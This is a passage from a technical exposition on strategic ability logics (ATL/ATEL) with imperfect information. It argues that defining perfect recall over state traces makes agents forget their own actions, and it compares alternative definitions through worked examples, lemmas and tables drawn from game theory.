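3. K_a ∃s [s]Φ: a knows that some uniform strategy guarantees Φ. This is having a strategy *de dicto*.
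4. ∃s K_a [s]Φ: there is a uniform strategy of which a knows that it guarantees Φ. This is having a strategy *de re*, or subjective ability.

The robber has the first three, since for every possible code there is a uniform strategy of typing it, but not the fourth.

Jamroga and van der Hoek built the fourth level into the strategic operator by changing which outcomes count. After a trace λ, the paths that agent a considers possible under strategy s are those that begin with some trace λ′ ≈_a λ and then follow s. The trace λ′ itself need not follow s because, as Jamroga remarks, no agent can plan the past. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩_K(a) Φ is true after λ if a has a uniform strategy that makes Φ true on all these paths. In the card game, this formula is false for player 1 after the deal, as it should be.

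Coalitions also face a coordination problem. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails and win if they show the same. They have common knowledge that "both heads" wins and that "both tails" wins, but without communication they can still fail to choose the same strategy. Jamroga and van der Hoek concluded that no single operator fits every coalition. They write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_K(Γ) Φ to mean that A has a strategy for Φ and that the agents in Γ can identify it. K can stand for common knowledge, distributed knowledge or what everyone in Γ knows. The group Γ may be A itself, a leader within A, or outsiders. For instance, a train in the tunnel can identify the right next move for the controller, even when the controller cannot.

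The number of operators soon became a problem. *Strategic Ability under Uncertainty*, a later paper by Jamroga and van der Hoek, called their original notation and terminology for ATOL "rather unfortunate" and proposed a simpler version. Jamroga and Ågotnes went back to a single strategic operator by evaluating formulas at sets of states. In their logic, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Φ is true at a set Q if a has one strategy that succeeds from every state in Q. A new operator for *constructive knowledge* moves evaluation from a state to the set of all states that a cannot distinguish from it. Placed in front of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Φ, it expresses that a has a strategy *de re*, while the ordinary K_a still expresses that a has one *de dicto*.

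### The shell game

An ATL* formula can contain one claim about ability inside another. In an election, for example, a voter may be able to prevent a coercer from having a strategy that punishes exactly those who disobey. *Agents With Truly Perfect Recall in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, 2014) shows that the standard semantics makes agents forget their earlier observations when it evaluates the inner claim, even if they are assumed to have perfect recall. This happens because the semantics treats the state just reached as the start of the game.

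The full account by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, uses a simple shell game:

1. In q0, the shuffler puts a ball in the left or the right of two open shells. The game moves to q1 or q1′, and the guesser can see where the ball is.
2. The shuffler turns the shells over. The game moves to q2 or q2′, which look the same to the guesser.
3. The guesser picks a shell and wins if the ball is in it.

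At q0, the guesser can force a win by picking left after q0 q1 q2 and right after q0 q1′ q2′. This strategy is uniform, because the traces differ visibly at the second position. Yet if one evaluates the guesser's ability at q2 by itself, the trace consists of q2 alone, which looks like q2′. No single pick wins in both, so ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is false at q2. Since the shuffler can make sure that the game reaches such a state, the formula

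⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win

is true at q0. So the guesser can win whatever the shuffler does, and at the same time the shuffler can deprive the guesser of the ability to win.

Bulling and colleagues avoid this with a *no-forgetting semantics*, which evaluates every formula at a position k on a path λ. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true there if A has a uniform collective strategy that makes γ true from position k on, along every path in a certain set. The set contains each path that begins with a trace some member of A cannot distinguish from λ[0..k] and then follows the strategy. After q0 q1 q2, the guesser remembers q1 and picks the left shell, so the shuffler cannot take the ability away. Bulling and colleagues note that ATEL-R* already had a very similar semantics, but nobody had studied it further.

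The change also affects knowledge, because ATL* can express knowledge without a special operator. The formula ⊥ U φ requires ⊥ to be true until φ is, but ⊥ is always false, so φ must be true now. Under the standard semantics, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(⊥ U φ) therefore means that φ is true in every state that looks the same to a as the current one, which is state-based knowledge. Under the no-forgetting semantics, the same formula expresses knowledge based on the state trace.

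The two semantics agree when agents have perfect information and, more surprisingly, for objective ability. For subjective ability, each distinguishes some models that the other does not. Consider two models in which a0 leads to a1, b0 leads to b1, and different actions win in a1 and b1. The agent can tell a0 from b0 in both models, but can tell a1 from b1 only in the first. Under the standard semantics, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩X win is true at a0 only in the first model. Under the no-forgetting semantics, no formula distinguishes the models at a0, because an agent that remembers a0 knows that it is now in a1. As Bulling and colleagues acknowledge, the no-forgetting semantics still makes agents forget their own actions, because its paths contain only states.

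### Recall with and without a clock

The relation ≈_a links only traces of equal length, so the agent always knows how many steps have passed. This is called *synchronous* recall. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) write in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* that a synchronous observer "knows that a transition has occurred even if the observation has not changed". Under *asynchronous* recall, the agent has no clock and notices only changes in what it observes.

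An agent without a clock has observed "hall, door" at the first door and has the same record at the second, because it does not register the repeated observation. It no longer knows which door it is at, so it cannot plan to push the first and pull the second.

Witzel (2018), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, defines perfect recall much as Halpern and colleagues do, which leaves open whether the agent has a clock. Perfect recall together with a clock amounts to the principle that if the agent knows that p will be true after the next step, then after that step it knows that p is true. Witzel's models cannot express the game theorists' definition of perfect recall as remembering one's own actions, because events in these models do not belong to any particular agent.

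### Knowledge as a comparison of paths

A *hyperproperty* is a property of several paths taken together. Many security requirements are hyperproperties. For example, two runs of a program that differ only in their secret inputs must look the same to an outsider. Knowledge also involves comparing paths, since K_a φ concerns all the paths that look like the actual one so far.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), made this connection precise with HyperLTL, a temporal logic whose formulas quantify over paths by name. They proved that HyperLTL can express everything a standard temporal logic with K_a can express under synchronous perfect recall. The same holds for asynchronous recall under an additional assumption about the models. Agents in such logics usually observe the values of certain propositions, as in *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for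 Hyperproperties* (2024), so an action changes what an agent knows only if it affects one of these propositions.

*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) extends the connection to strategies. It translates between two versions of strategy logic, a relative of ATL with explicit quantifiers over strategies. In one version, an agent's strategy can depend only on what the agent observes. The other, HyperSL, gives strategies full information but lets formulas compare several paths. The translations work in both directions for formulas without the kind of nested abilities found in the shell game.

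To express imperfect information in HyperSL, they turn uniformity into a hyperproperty: on any two paths, a strategy must choose the same action for as long as the paths look alike. The translation has three steps:

1. Each state of a new model also contains the joint action that led to it. For every agent i and action α, a proposition is true exactly when i has just performed α. Further propositions ensure that no two states have the same description.
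2. A formula ind describes when the current states of two paths look alike.
3. For each agent i, another formula requires that i's next action be the same on both paths until ind becomes false, if it ever does.

Each extended state in this translation combines a state with an action, but Beutner and Finkbeiner define the new model's observation relation so that it ignores the actions. Two extended states look alike exactly when the original states did. The recorded actions are used to check that a strategy made the same choice on both paths. In the two-room model, the agent still cannot tell (sL, left) from (sR, right), although each contains the action it has just performed.

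## Why the actions must be recorded too

After going left, the agent in the two-room model cannot tell its state trace, s0 sL, from s0 sR, which ends in a state where inL is false. So K_a inL is false, even though the agent remembers every state it has observed. Waiting does not help, because s0 sL sL looks like s0 sR sR, and the same is true of longer traces, so under the state-trace definition the agent never learns which room it chose to enter.

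What the trace lacks is the choice itself. Let two histories look alike to a only if a also took the same action at every step. Then no other history looks like s0, left, sL, and K_a inL is true as soon as the agent arrives. In the hallway, the two definitions agree on what the agent can bring about and disagree on what it can come to know:

| Formula at s0 | State traces | Histories with a's own actions |
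|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X inL | true | true |
| K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X inL | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X K_a inL | false | true |

On state traces, neither choice makes K_a inL true. Going left leads to sL, where a does not know inL, and going right leads to sR, where inL is false.

The problem is not peculiar to this model. If an agent knows that action α will make φ true whatever the others do, and then performs α, it should know φ afterwards. This always holds if the agent's own actions count:

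1. Let h be the history before the action and g the history after it. Take any history g′ that looks like g to a.
2. Without its last step, g′ is a history h′ that looks like h to a.
3. In the last step of g′, a performed α, because it did so in g.
4. At h, a knew that α would make φ true. So α makes φ true after h′ as well, and φ is true at g′.

On state traces, the third step fails because a may have acted differently in g′. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's formula for perfect recall, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X K_a φ, expresses a similar idea but is also false for the blind agent at the light switch. The blind agent is not a counterexample to the principle above, because that principle starts from knowledge about a particular action.

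Leaving out actions distorts abilities too. Suppose each room has a red and a green button, and a safe opens if the agent presses red in the left-hand room or green in the right-hand room. Any other press jams it. From the hallway, the plan "go left, then press red" opens the safe under both definitions. Once the agent has gone left, subjective ability requires a single strategy that works after every trace that looks the same to the agent. On state traces, these include s0 sR, after which only green opens the safe, so the agent loses the ability to open it by going left. The agent keeps this ability if the traces also include its own actions.

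Defending the state-trace verdict by assuming that an agent does not notice its own actions would fit badly with the rest of the semantics. A uniform strategy assigns an action to what the agent has observed, so the agent can work out which action it is choosing. Jamroga and van der Hoek wanted agents to have the same memory for acting and for knowing, so an agent with perfect memory that chooses "left" on purpose should still know a moment later that it did.

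### Different actions, same state

In the two-room model, the two choices produce different state traces, so a finer relation between traces could separate them. But when different actions lead to the same state, no relation between state traces can distinguish the actions.

Suppose a closed box is either empty (state e) or contains a silent alarm (state m). An agent can't tell these two states apart. It can either shake the box or wait. Shaking the box in state m leads to state r, where the alarm rings permanently. In every other case, the state doesn't change.

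Suppose the box is empty. The state trace is e e whether the agent shakes the box or waits, but only shaking lets the agent conclude that there is no alarm inside. If it shakes the box and hears nothing, the only alternative history with the same action is m, shake, r, and the agent can distinguish r from e. If it waits, it also hears nothing but learns nothing, because m, wait, m looks the same as e, wait, e.

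A formula evaluated on state traces has only one truth value at e e, whether the agent shook the box or waited. K_a empty therefore has the wrong truth value in one of the two cases, whichever relation between traces one chooses. The standard relation links e e to m m, so the agent does not know that the box is empty even after shaking it. If the relation did not link e e to m m, the agent would know that the box is empty even after merely waiting.

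The carriage with two robots is a similar case. When it stays at position 1, either both robots pushed or both waited. Robot 1 can see that the carriage has not moved, so if the robot remembers pushing, it can infer that robot 2 pushed too. It could not infer this from the trace q1 q1 alone, which does not record its action.

### Seeing what someone else does

Remembering one's own actions is not always enough. Suppose b puts a coin into one of two opaque boxes while a watches. The game moves from c0 to cL or cR, depending on b's choice. These two states look alike to a, whose only action is to wait.

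If traces record only states, agent a does not know where the coin is. If they also record a's own actions, a still cannot tell the two histories apart, because it waited in both. But a saw which box agent b reached for, so it should know that the coin is in that box.

If a had its back turned, a would not know. The states and transitions would be the same whether or not a was watching, so the model must specify separately which of b's actions a can tell apart. Alternatively, a modeller could add a visible intermediate state in which b's hand is in the left-hand box, much as the shell game begins with open shells.

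### Three ways to take account of actions

Let h = q0 α1 q1 … αn qn be a history, and let αi(b) be b's part in the joint action αi. Let h′ be a second history, with states qi′ and joint actions αi′.

#### The agent's own actions

Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020), in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, study when two game structures satisfy the same ATL formulas. In their semantics, h and h′ look alike to a if and only if

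- they have the same length;
- qi ∼_a qi′ for every i from 0 to n;
- αi(a) = αi′(a) for every i from 1 to n.

The same relation determines both what a knows and which strategies are uniform. It gives the right results for the two rooms and the box, but for the coin only if a cannot see b's choice. Dima, Enea and Guelev had used a similar condition for coalitions in 2010.

In the models of Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, one joint action can have several possible results. If "left" sometimes took the agent to the right-hand room, the agent would remember choosing "left" but still not know where it was. Under this relation, an agent knows what it did, but knows the result only as far as the action determines it.

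#### An observation relation on actions

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) extends a's observation relation to cover actions as well as states. Two joint actions α and β look alike to a if α(b) ∼_a β(b) for every agent b. Two histories look alike to a if they have the same length and their states and joint actions look alike at every step. In the coin model, we can now specify whether a can tell "left" from "right". If it can, a knows where the coin is. If a has its back turned, we set left ∼_a right.

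The relation ∼_a ignores who performs an action, which causes trouble when an agent is both actor and observer. Suppose agents a and b can each go left or right, and a cannot see which b chooses. Setting left ∼_a right to model this also makes a unable to distinguish its own two actions in a history. Sierra Miranda and Studer assume that agents know their own strategies, which can compensate for this. A more direct solution is a separate relation ∼_{a,b} for each observer a and actor b. If a can tell all its own actions apart and none of anyone else's, the result is the relation of Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues.

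In *A Dynamic-Epistemic Logic for Mobile Structured Agents*, what an agent can distinguish depends on who acts. Each action involves two parties, such as a virus that enters a cell and the cell that accepts it. An agent that took part, either directly or through an agent it contains, knows exactly which action occurred, including its partner's half. It cannot tell apart actions in which it had no part.

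#### Public actions

The third approach leaves the relation between state traces alone and restricts the models. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, say that a game structure has only *public actions* if the following holds for every agent a, all states s and s′, and all joint actions J and J′:

if s ∼_a s′ and J ≠ J′, then o(s, J) and o(s′, J′) look different to a.

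Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so the condition also applies when s and s′ are the same state. Different joint actions in one state must therefore lead to states that every agent can tell apart. The two-room model violates this in the hallway, the box model in state e, and the coin model in c0.

In a model with public actions, if two traces differ in the joint action at some step, the states after that step look different to every agent. Two traces can therefore look alike to an agent only if the same joint actions produced them, so comparing states is enough. One way to construct such a model is to store the latest joint action in each state and make it visible to every agent.

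The condition suits bridge, poker and battleships, where players are uncertain about the deal or the initial positions but see every move. It also makes model checking decidable. But it does not fit situations where some actions are private, such as a sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder knows only their own bid.

Even if agents see every action, they may not know what to conclude from it. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues use the muddy children puzzle as an example. Each child sees whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see their own. In every round, the father announces either that at least one child is muddy or that none is. Each state records which foreheads are muddy and the last joint action. According to the paper, the father alone can ensure that every child knows whether they are muddy. His strategy is to announce in round i that at least one child is muddy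 if child i is muddy, and otherwise that none is.

Under the paper's definition of knowledge, this is false. The model lets the father make either statement in any state, whether or not it is true. So for every history, there is another in which everyone says the same things but child i's forehead is different. Child i can't tell the two histories apart and so never learns anything about their own forehead. The children could learn from the announcements if they knew the father's strategy, or if the model allowed him to make only true statements. In a model with only true statements, if exactly one child is muddy, that child learns it from the first announcement, because they see no mud on anyone else.

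### Remembering only the last action

An agent *a* with imperfect recall cannot compare whole histories, but it may still know what it has just done. When knowledge is based on the *current observation plus the last observed action*, two histories look alike to *a* if their last states look alike and either *a* observed the same last action in both or neither history contains an action yet. The last observed action can be *a*'s own or, if *a* sees what the others do, the last joint action. The histories may differ in length, so *a* does not keep track of how many steps have passed.

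In the two-room model, such an agent knows on arrival that it is in the left-hand room, because it has just gone left. After it waits for one step, it no longer knows which room it is in, because its last action would be "wait" in either room.

The table shows whether a knows the relevant fact under each definition. In the coin model, a is watching and can tell b's actions apart.

| What a can compare | Two rooms, on arrival | Two rooms, after waiting once | Box, after shaking | Coin, after b's move |
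|---|---|---|---|---|
| current observation | no | no | no | no |
| state trace | no | no | no | no |
| current observation and own last action | yes | no | yes | no |
| current observation and last joint action | yes | no | yes | yes |
| state trace and own actions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| state trace and all joint actions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row also applies to Sierra Miranda and Studer's relation if agent a can tell all actions apart. State traces give the same verdicts if we turn the three models into models with public actions by storing the last joint action in every state.

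The "no" in the table's first row is correct, because an agent with no memory does lose track of its choice. Whether the last action belongs to the current observation depends on the agent. For example, a robot's position sensor may give no information about the last motor command, but its control program may still hold that command in a register. The "no" entries for the state trace are harder to defend, because that definition is meant for agents that remember everything they have observed.

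### Perfect recall in game theory

Game theorists have included the player's own actions in the definition of perfect recall from the start. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, quote the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who explained in 1953 that under perfect recall the rules let each player remember their own earlier choices and whatever they knew when making them.

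The formal definition uses *information sets*, which are sets of histories that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to act. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) defines X_i(h) as the sequence of information sets that player i has encountered along history h, together with the actions i chose there. Player i has perfect recall if X_i(h) is the same for any two histories in one of i's information sets.

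In the two-room model, state traces put the two arrivals into one information set, R. The sequences leading up to it are

- {s0}, left, R for the history that ends in sL;
- {s0}, right, R for the history that ends in sR.

An agent whose knowledge rests on state traces does not have perfect recall in Kuhn's sense. For game theorists, a history is a sequence of actions, so shaking and waiting always lead to different points in the game tree, even if nothing else changes. The problem with the box therefore cannot arise in the same form.

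*Recall in extensive form games* (Ritzberger, 1999) showed that perfect recall has three separate components: players remember what they did, they remember what they knew, and their information sets have a clear order in time. The two-room agent violates only the first, since it still knows that it was in the hallway and that this was earlier. Schlegel and Sun, who study players that can commit to forgetting, give an example in which the player loses knowledge instead. A player sees an opponent choose A or B and then takes a pill that erases this observation. The player remembers their own action, taking the pill, but no longer knows what the opponent chose.

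Giacomo Bonanno's paper *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* isolates the half of what game theorists call perfect recall that concerns knowledge. This half, "memory of past knowledge", requires players to remember at every point what they knew at earlier points. The two-room agent satisfies this requirement, so recall of states in logics of strategic ability resembles this half of perfect recall.

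An agent without a clock can violate the requirement of a clear order in time. At the two identical doors, it has the same information before and after going through the first, so its information set contains both a history and a continuation of that history. Game theorists call this *absent-mindedness*, because the player does not remember whether they have already acted.

Kuhn's condition does not require players to see what others do. In Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), an employer offers a job to one of two candidates, Yvonne and Fran, and turns to the other if the first declines. When Yvonne gets the offer, she does not know whether Fran has already turned it down. She still has perfect recall, because she has forgotten nothing she did or knew. Similarly, a can have perfect recall without knowing where the coin is, if a could not see b's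 choice. If a did see it, the two histories should not be in the same information set.

Game theorists have a practical reason for requiring players to remember their own moves. A *mixed strategy* picks a complete plan at random before the game, whereas a *behaviour strategy* randomises separately at each decision. Kuhn's theorem states that, with perfect recall, players can achieve the same results with either. The rooms with the red and green buttons show how this breaks down. Suppose the agent tosses a coin beforehand and follows "left, then red" or "right, then green". It ends up in each room half of the time and always opens the safe. Now suppose that it randomises separately at each step, going left with probability p and then pressing red with probability r, without remembering where it went. It opens the safe with probability

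pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

For p = 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever r is. If the agent remembers its first action, it can again go left half of the time and always press the correct button. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness (2025)* describes a similar case, in which a player cannot carry out a strategy because she has forgotten whether she played left or right.

Battigalli and Generoso separate the information players receive during a game from what they retain, which makes it easier to see where the state-trace definition goes wrong. After every stage, each player observes their own action and receives a message, which may depend on that action, as the sound from the box does. In a casual game of chess, players see each move but have to remember the earlier ones, whereas an online platform also displays a record of all moves. Battigalli and Generoso prove that information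 sets satisfy perfect recall if and only if they can arise from such a flow of actions and messages for players who forget nothing.

In these terms, the observation relation on states describes only the messages. An agent that remembers its whole state trace retains all of them, but its own actions were never among them, so better memory cannot help. Witzel notes that adding the condition that agents observe their own actions does not require changing the definition of recall.

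### The client and the server

Jamroga recognised the problem in the thesis that introduces ATEL-R*. In its example of a client and a server, a variable x can be 0, 1 or 2. In each step, the client asks to add 1 or 2 to x, modulo 3, and the server accepts or rejects the request. The client cannot tell 0 from 1, and the server cannot tell 0 from 2. Remembering past states helps neither of them, but Jamroga adds that realistic agents would also remember their own decisions, and that this would improve the client's knowledge.

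To show this, Jamroga extends the model so that both agents remember their decisions. According to the thesis, once x has been 2, the client knows the value of x from then on. This holds for the first step. When x is 2, the client knows it. If the client then asks to add 1, x becomes 0 or stays at 2, and if it asks to add 2, x becomes 1 or stays at 2. In either case, the client can tell the two results apart. From state traces alone, it could not tell whether x had gone from 2 to 0 or from 2 to 1.

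The claim fails at the next step, however. The table covers all cases in which the client knows the current value:

| Value | Request | If accepted | If rejected | Does the client know the new value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | add 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | add 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | add 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | add 2 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | add 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | add 2 | 0 | 1 | no |

Suppose x is 2 and the client twice asks the server to add 1. If the server accepts the first request, x becomes 0, and the client knows this. If the server also accepts the second, x becomes 1; otherwise it stays 0. The two values look alike to the client, and it made the same requests in both cases, so it no longer knows the value of x.

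As in the coin example, the client's problem is that it does not see what the other agent decided. If it also learned whether the server had accepted each request, Jamroga's claim would be true. The old value and the joint action together determine the new value, so a client that knows both always knows the new value.

The server gains less from remembering its own decisions, as Jamroga also observes. If x is 1 and the server accepts a request, x becomes 2 or 0, depending on what the client asked for. The server cannot tell these two values apart, even if it remembers accepting the request. But if it remembers rejecting every request, it knows that x has never changed, even when it cannot tell whether x is 0 or 2.

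In the railway example, the controller's own decision does determine the result. Suppose both trains are waiting and the controller lets one into the tunnel. The two possible results look alike to it, just as the two rooms do to the agent in the hallway, but if it remembers which train it let in, it knows which one is in the tunnel.

A weaker version of the claim about the client holds even if the client never sees the server's decisions. Once x has been 2, the client can make sure it always knows the value of x. At 0 it asks to add 2, and at 1 it asks to add 1. If the server accepts, x becomes 2, which the client recognises, and if the server rejects the request, x keeps the value the client already knew. At 2, either request is safe.

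## Recovering forgotten actions from the strategy or from the state

Defenders of state traces can answer the argument from the two-room model in two ways. They can point out that an agent that knows its own strategy can work out what it did, or they can write the last joint action into the state so that a sequence of states also contains the actions. Both answers work under certain conditions but fail for some agents with imperfect recall.

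### Working out the action from the strategy

Suppose the agent in the two-room model follows the strategy "go left" and knows that it does. If it considers only histories that follow this strategy, it can rule out having gone right, so on arrival it knows that it is in the left-hand room.

This reasoning works whenever the strategy is *deterministic*, meaning that it prescribes exactly one action in each situation, and uniform over state traces.

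Lemma. Let s_a be a deterministic strategy of agent a that is uniform over state traces. If two histories follow s_a and their state traces look alike to a, then a performed the same actions in both.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. Histories with no steps contain no actions, so there is nothing to compare.
2. Suppose the lemma holds for histories with n steps, and let h and h′ have n + 1 steps. Remove the last step from each. The shortened histories still follow s_a, and their traces still look alike, because the relation compares traces position by position. So a's first n actions are the same in both.
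3. In the last step, a did what s_a prescribes after the shortened traces. Since these look alike and s_a is uniform, that action is also the same.

For histories that follow the strategy, comparing state traces alone therefore gives the same result as comparing state traces together with a's own actions. The lemma does not extend to other agents' actions. In the coin example, a's strategy is to wait, and a can infer nothing from that about where b put the coin.

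For a similar reason, remembering actions does not help an agent achieve more from the start of a game. If a deterministic strategy depends on the agent's own past actions, an agent that remembers only states can imitate it and get the same outcomes. It works out its first action from its first observation, its second action from the first two observations and the first action, and so on.

Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, define recall by state traces, although they acknowledge that players may then forget what they did. They keep the definition because it is standard and because remembering one's actions does not affect whether a team has a winning strategy or a game has a *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. The imitation argument also covers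 Nash equilibria. Each imitating player responds to the others exactly as before. When a player considers switching, the others' strategies are fixed, so each new strategy leads to a single course of events and the player never needs to tell two histories apart.

### Where the lemma stops

The lemma fails if a strategy permits several actions after the same trace. Berthon and colleagues also allow *nondeterministic* strategies, which give a set of permitted actions after each trace. If the agent's strategy permits both "left" and "right" in the hallway, both histories are consistent with it, so knowing the strategy does not reveal which room the agent is in.

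The same is true of strategies that choose at random, and here forgetting its actions can also reduce what an agent can achieve. Suppose that as the agent enters one of the two rooms, a guard searches one of them and catches the agent if it is there. If the agent escapes, it must then open the safe as before, by pressing red in the left-hand room or green in the right-hand room. An agent that remembers where it went can choose a room by tossing a coin and then press the correct button. This strategy opens the safe with probability 1/2 whichever room the guard searches.

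Suppose the agent goes left with probability p and then, without remembering where it went, presses red with probability r. It succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) if the guard searches the left-hand room, and with probability pr if the guard searches the right-hand room. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The agent can therefore guarantee only half as much as before.

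In *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) compare players who see which action their random choice produced with players who do not. Their games have two players with partial observation, one of whom tries to reach a target with probability 1. A player who sees their own actions needs memory at most exponential in the size of the game, but one who does not may need an amount that no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound. Researchers had believed that the two cases were essentially equivalent.

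A second limit is that the agent may end up in a situation its strategy was meant to avoid. Suppose the agent's strategy is "go left", but it goes right by mistake. If it considers only histories that follow its strategy, it concludes that it is in the left-hand room. Nothing it sees will correct this belief, because the rooms look the same. The belief is false, so it is not knowledge. An agent that remembers its actual choice does not form this false belief.

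In most of the logics discussed so far, the agent cannot use its strategy for reasoning. To evaluate ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X K_a inL, we choose a strategy for a, but the truth condition for K_a does not involve that strategy, so s0 sR still counts as an alternative to s0 sL. The lemma therefore supports a semantics in which the strategy is still available when we evaluate K_a, rather than these logics' definitions of knowledge as they stand. Huang and van der Meyden's systems have such a semantics, because each strategy is part of the global state.

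#### Knowing the strategy but not the action

Even with such a semantics, the lemma does not hold for agents with imperfect recall. One counterexample is a model with four states. The agent starts in u1, where it has observation 1, or in u2, where it has observation 2. From either state, going left leads to vL and going right leads to vR. The agent has observation 3 in both vL and vR.

Suppose the agent has no memory and follows this strategy:

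- on observation 1, go left;
- on observation 2, go right;
- on observation 3, wait.

It starts in u1, goes left and arrives in vL. Two histories now fit its strategy and its current observation:

- u1, left, vL;
- u2, right, vR.

The agent knows its strategy but not which action it took. If it remembered its state trace, it would know that it started with observation 1 and could infer that it went left. The proof of the lemma fails at step 2 because two histories can now look alike even though their shortened versions look different.

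An agent without memory can infer its last action from its strategy only if the strategy prescribes the same action at every observation that could have come just before the current one. With the strategy "always go left", the agent in vL would know that it had gone left.

Knowing one's strategy and remembering one's last action help such agents in different ways, and neither is always better. In the four-state model, an agent that remembers its last action knows that it is in vL. In the two-room model, the same agent no longer knows which room it is in after waiting one step. But if every history starts in the hallway, an agent that knows its strategy is to go left can always rule out the right-hand room, even without any memory.

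### Subgame-perfect equilibria

Berthon and colleagues mention one exception to their claim that remembering actions makes no difference, which concerns *subgame-perfect equilibria*. In these, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from the start and after every history, including histories that arise only if someone departs from their strategy. Their example comes from an appendix to Bouyer's *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017), in which all players receive the same signal after each step and remember both the signals and their own actions. For instance, each device in a wireless network learns the total load on the network and remembers how strongly it transmitted.

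In the example, players A1 and A2 each choose a or b in state v0. If A1 chooses a and A2 chooses b, the game moves to v2. If both choose b, it moves to v3. In either state, A1 alone makes another choice, and neither player can tell v2 from v3 by observing the state. Bouyer considers strategies in which both players choose a in v0, and A1 would choose a in v2 and b in v3. A1 can follow this strategy by remembering their first choice. If traces record only states, however, v0 v2 and v0 v3 look the same to A1, so the strategy is not uniform because it chooses different actions after them.

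This shows that a particular equilibrium is lost if players forget their actions. Berthon and colleagues make the stronger claim that some games have a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if players remember them. The claim is true, as we can see by adding these payoffs:

| Where the game ends | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| in v0, because A2 chose a | wins | wins |
| in v2, after A1 chose a | wins | loses |
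| in v2, after A1 chose b | loses | wins |
| in v3, after A1 chose a | loses | wins |
| in v3, after A1 chose b | wins | loses |

If A1 remembers their first choice, the strategies above form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because A1 wins after every history and A2 would turn a win into a loss by choosing b. If A1 remembers only states, they must choose the same action in v2 and v3. Whichever action they choose, they lose in one of the two states and could win there by switching, so no combination of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

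A Nash equilibrium still exists in which both players choose a in v0, and A1 would choose a in both v2 and v3. If A2 switches to b, the game moves to v2, where A1 wins with a. The game reaches v3, where a is the wrong choice, only if A1 also departs from their own strategy, and the lemma does not cover such histories.

The example depends on the demand that players do well after every history. Berthon and colleagues note in their conclusion that a subgame, as the economist Reinhard Selten defined it, can begin only in a situation that all players know. A2 chose b on the way to both v2 and v3, so it cannot tell them apart even if it remembers that action. Neither state therefore begins a subgame in Selten's sense, and the Nash equilibrium just described is subgame-perfect under his definition.

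Bouyer's stricter requirement is closer to what logics of strategic ability can express. When one ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ is nested inside another, we have to determine whether a has a good strategy from some later point on, as in the safe example once the agent has entered a room.

### Storing the last action in the state

The other way to recover actions is to change the model. For a given concurrent game structure with observation relations, we build a new one as follows:

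- Its states are pairs (q, α), where q is an old state and α is the joint action that has just led to it. At the start there is no such action, so we add states (q, –).
- A joint action β leads from (q, α) to (o(q, β), β).
- The propositions and available actions in (q, α) are the same as in q.
- To agent a, (q, α) looks like (q′, α′) if q ∼_a q′ and a's own action is the same in α and α′. Starting states look like other starting states only.

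Every state trace of the new model contains a complete history of the old one. Two traces look alike to agent a exactly when a had the same observations and performed the same actions in both. In the two-room model, (sL, left) looks different from (sR, right), so the agent knows where it is. In the box example, shaking and waiting lead to different states, (e, shake) and (e, wait), although the box is empty in both. If a can also see what other agents do, those actions must match too.

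Without the change to the observation relation, agents would learn nothing from the stored actions, as in Beutner and Finkbeiner's models.

The construction goes back to Jamroga's 2003 workaround for models in which actions had no names, which was not meant to give agents a memory. Chatterjee and Doyen used the idea to show that a game in which players observe states and actions can be turned into one in which they observe only states, if each state contains the last action and the observations reveal as much of it as the player should see. Berthon and colleagues cite this remark to support their own definition. They regard recall of states alone as the most general option because one can always simulate players who remember their actions.

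The simulation makes the model larger because it may need |Ac|^|Ag| copies of each state, one for each joint action, where Ac is the set of actions and Ag is the set of agents. For three agents with four actions, that is up to 64 copies. The number of transitions leaving each state does not change. A full transition table already has an entry for every state and joint action, so at worst the new table has roughly the square of the old number of entries. If only one agent needs to remember its actions, storing that agent's action is enough and takes at most |Ac| copies of each state.

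Storing actions can also remove the hierarchy of observations that makes model checking possible. Berthon and colleagues give an algorithm that works when there is such a hierarchy, for example because agent a sees everything that agent b sees. Once the agents remember their own actions, a knows at least as much as b only if a also observes all of b's actions.

### When memoryless strategies use the stored action

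Storing the last action in the state can change what agents with imperfect recall can achieve from the start, because a memoryless strategy depends on the current state, which now includes that action. Agents with perfect recall can achieve the same things from the start either way.

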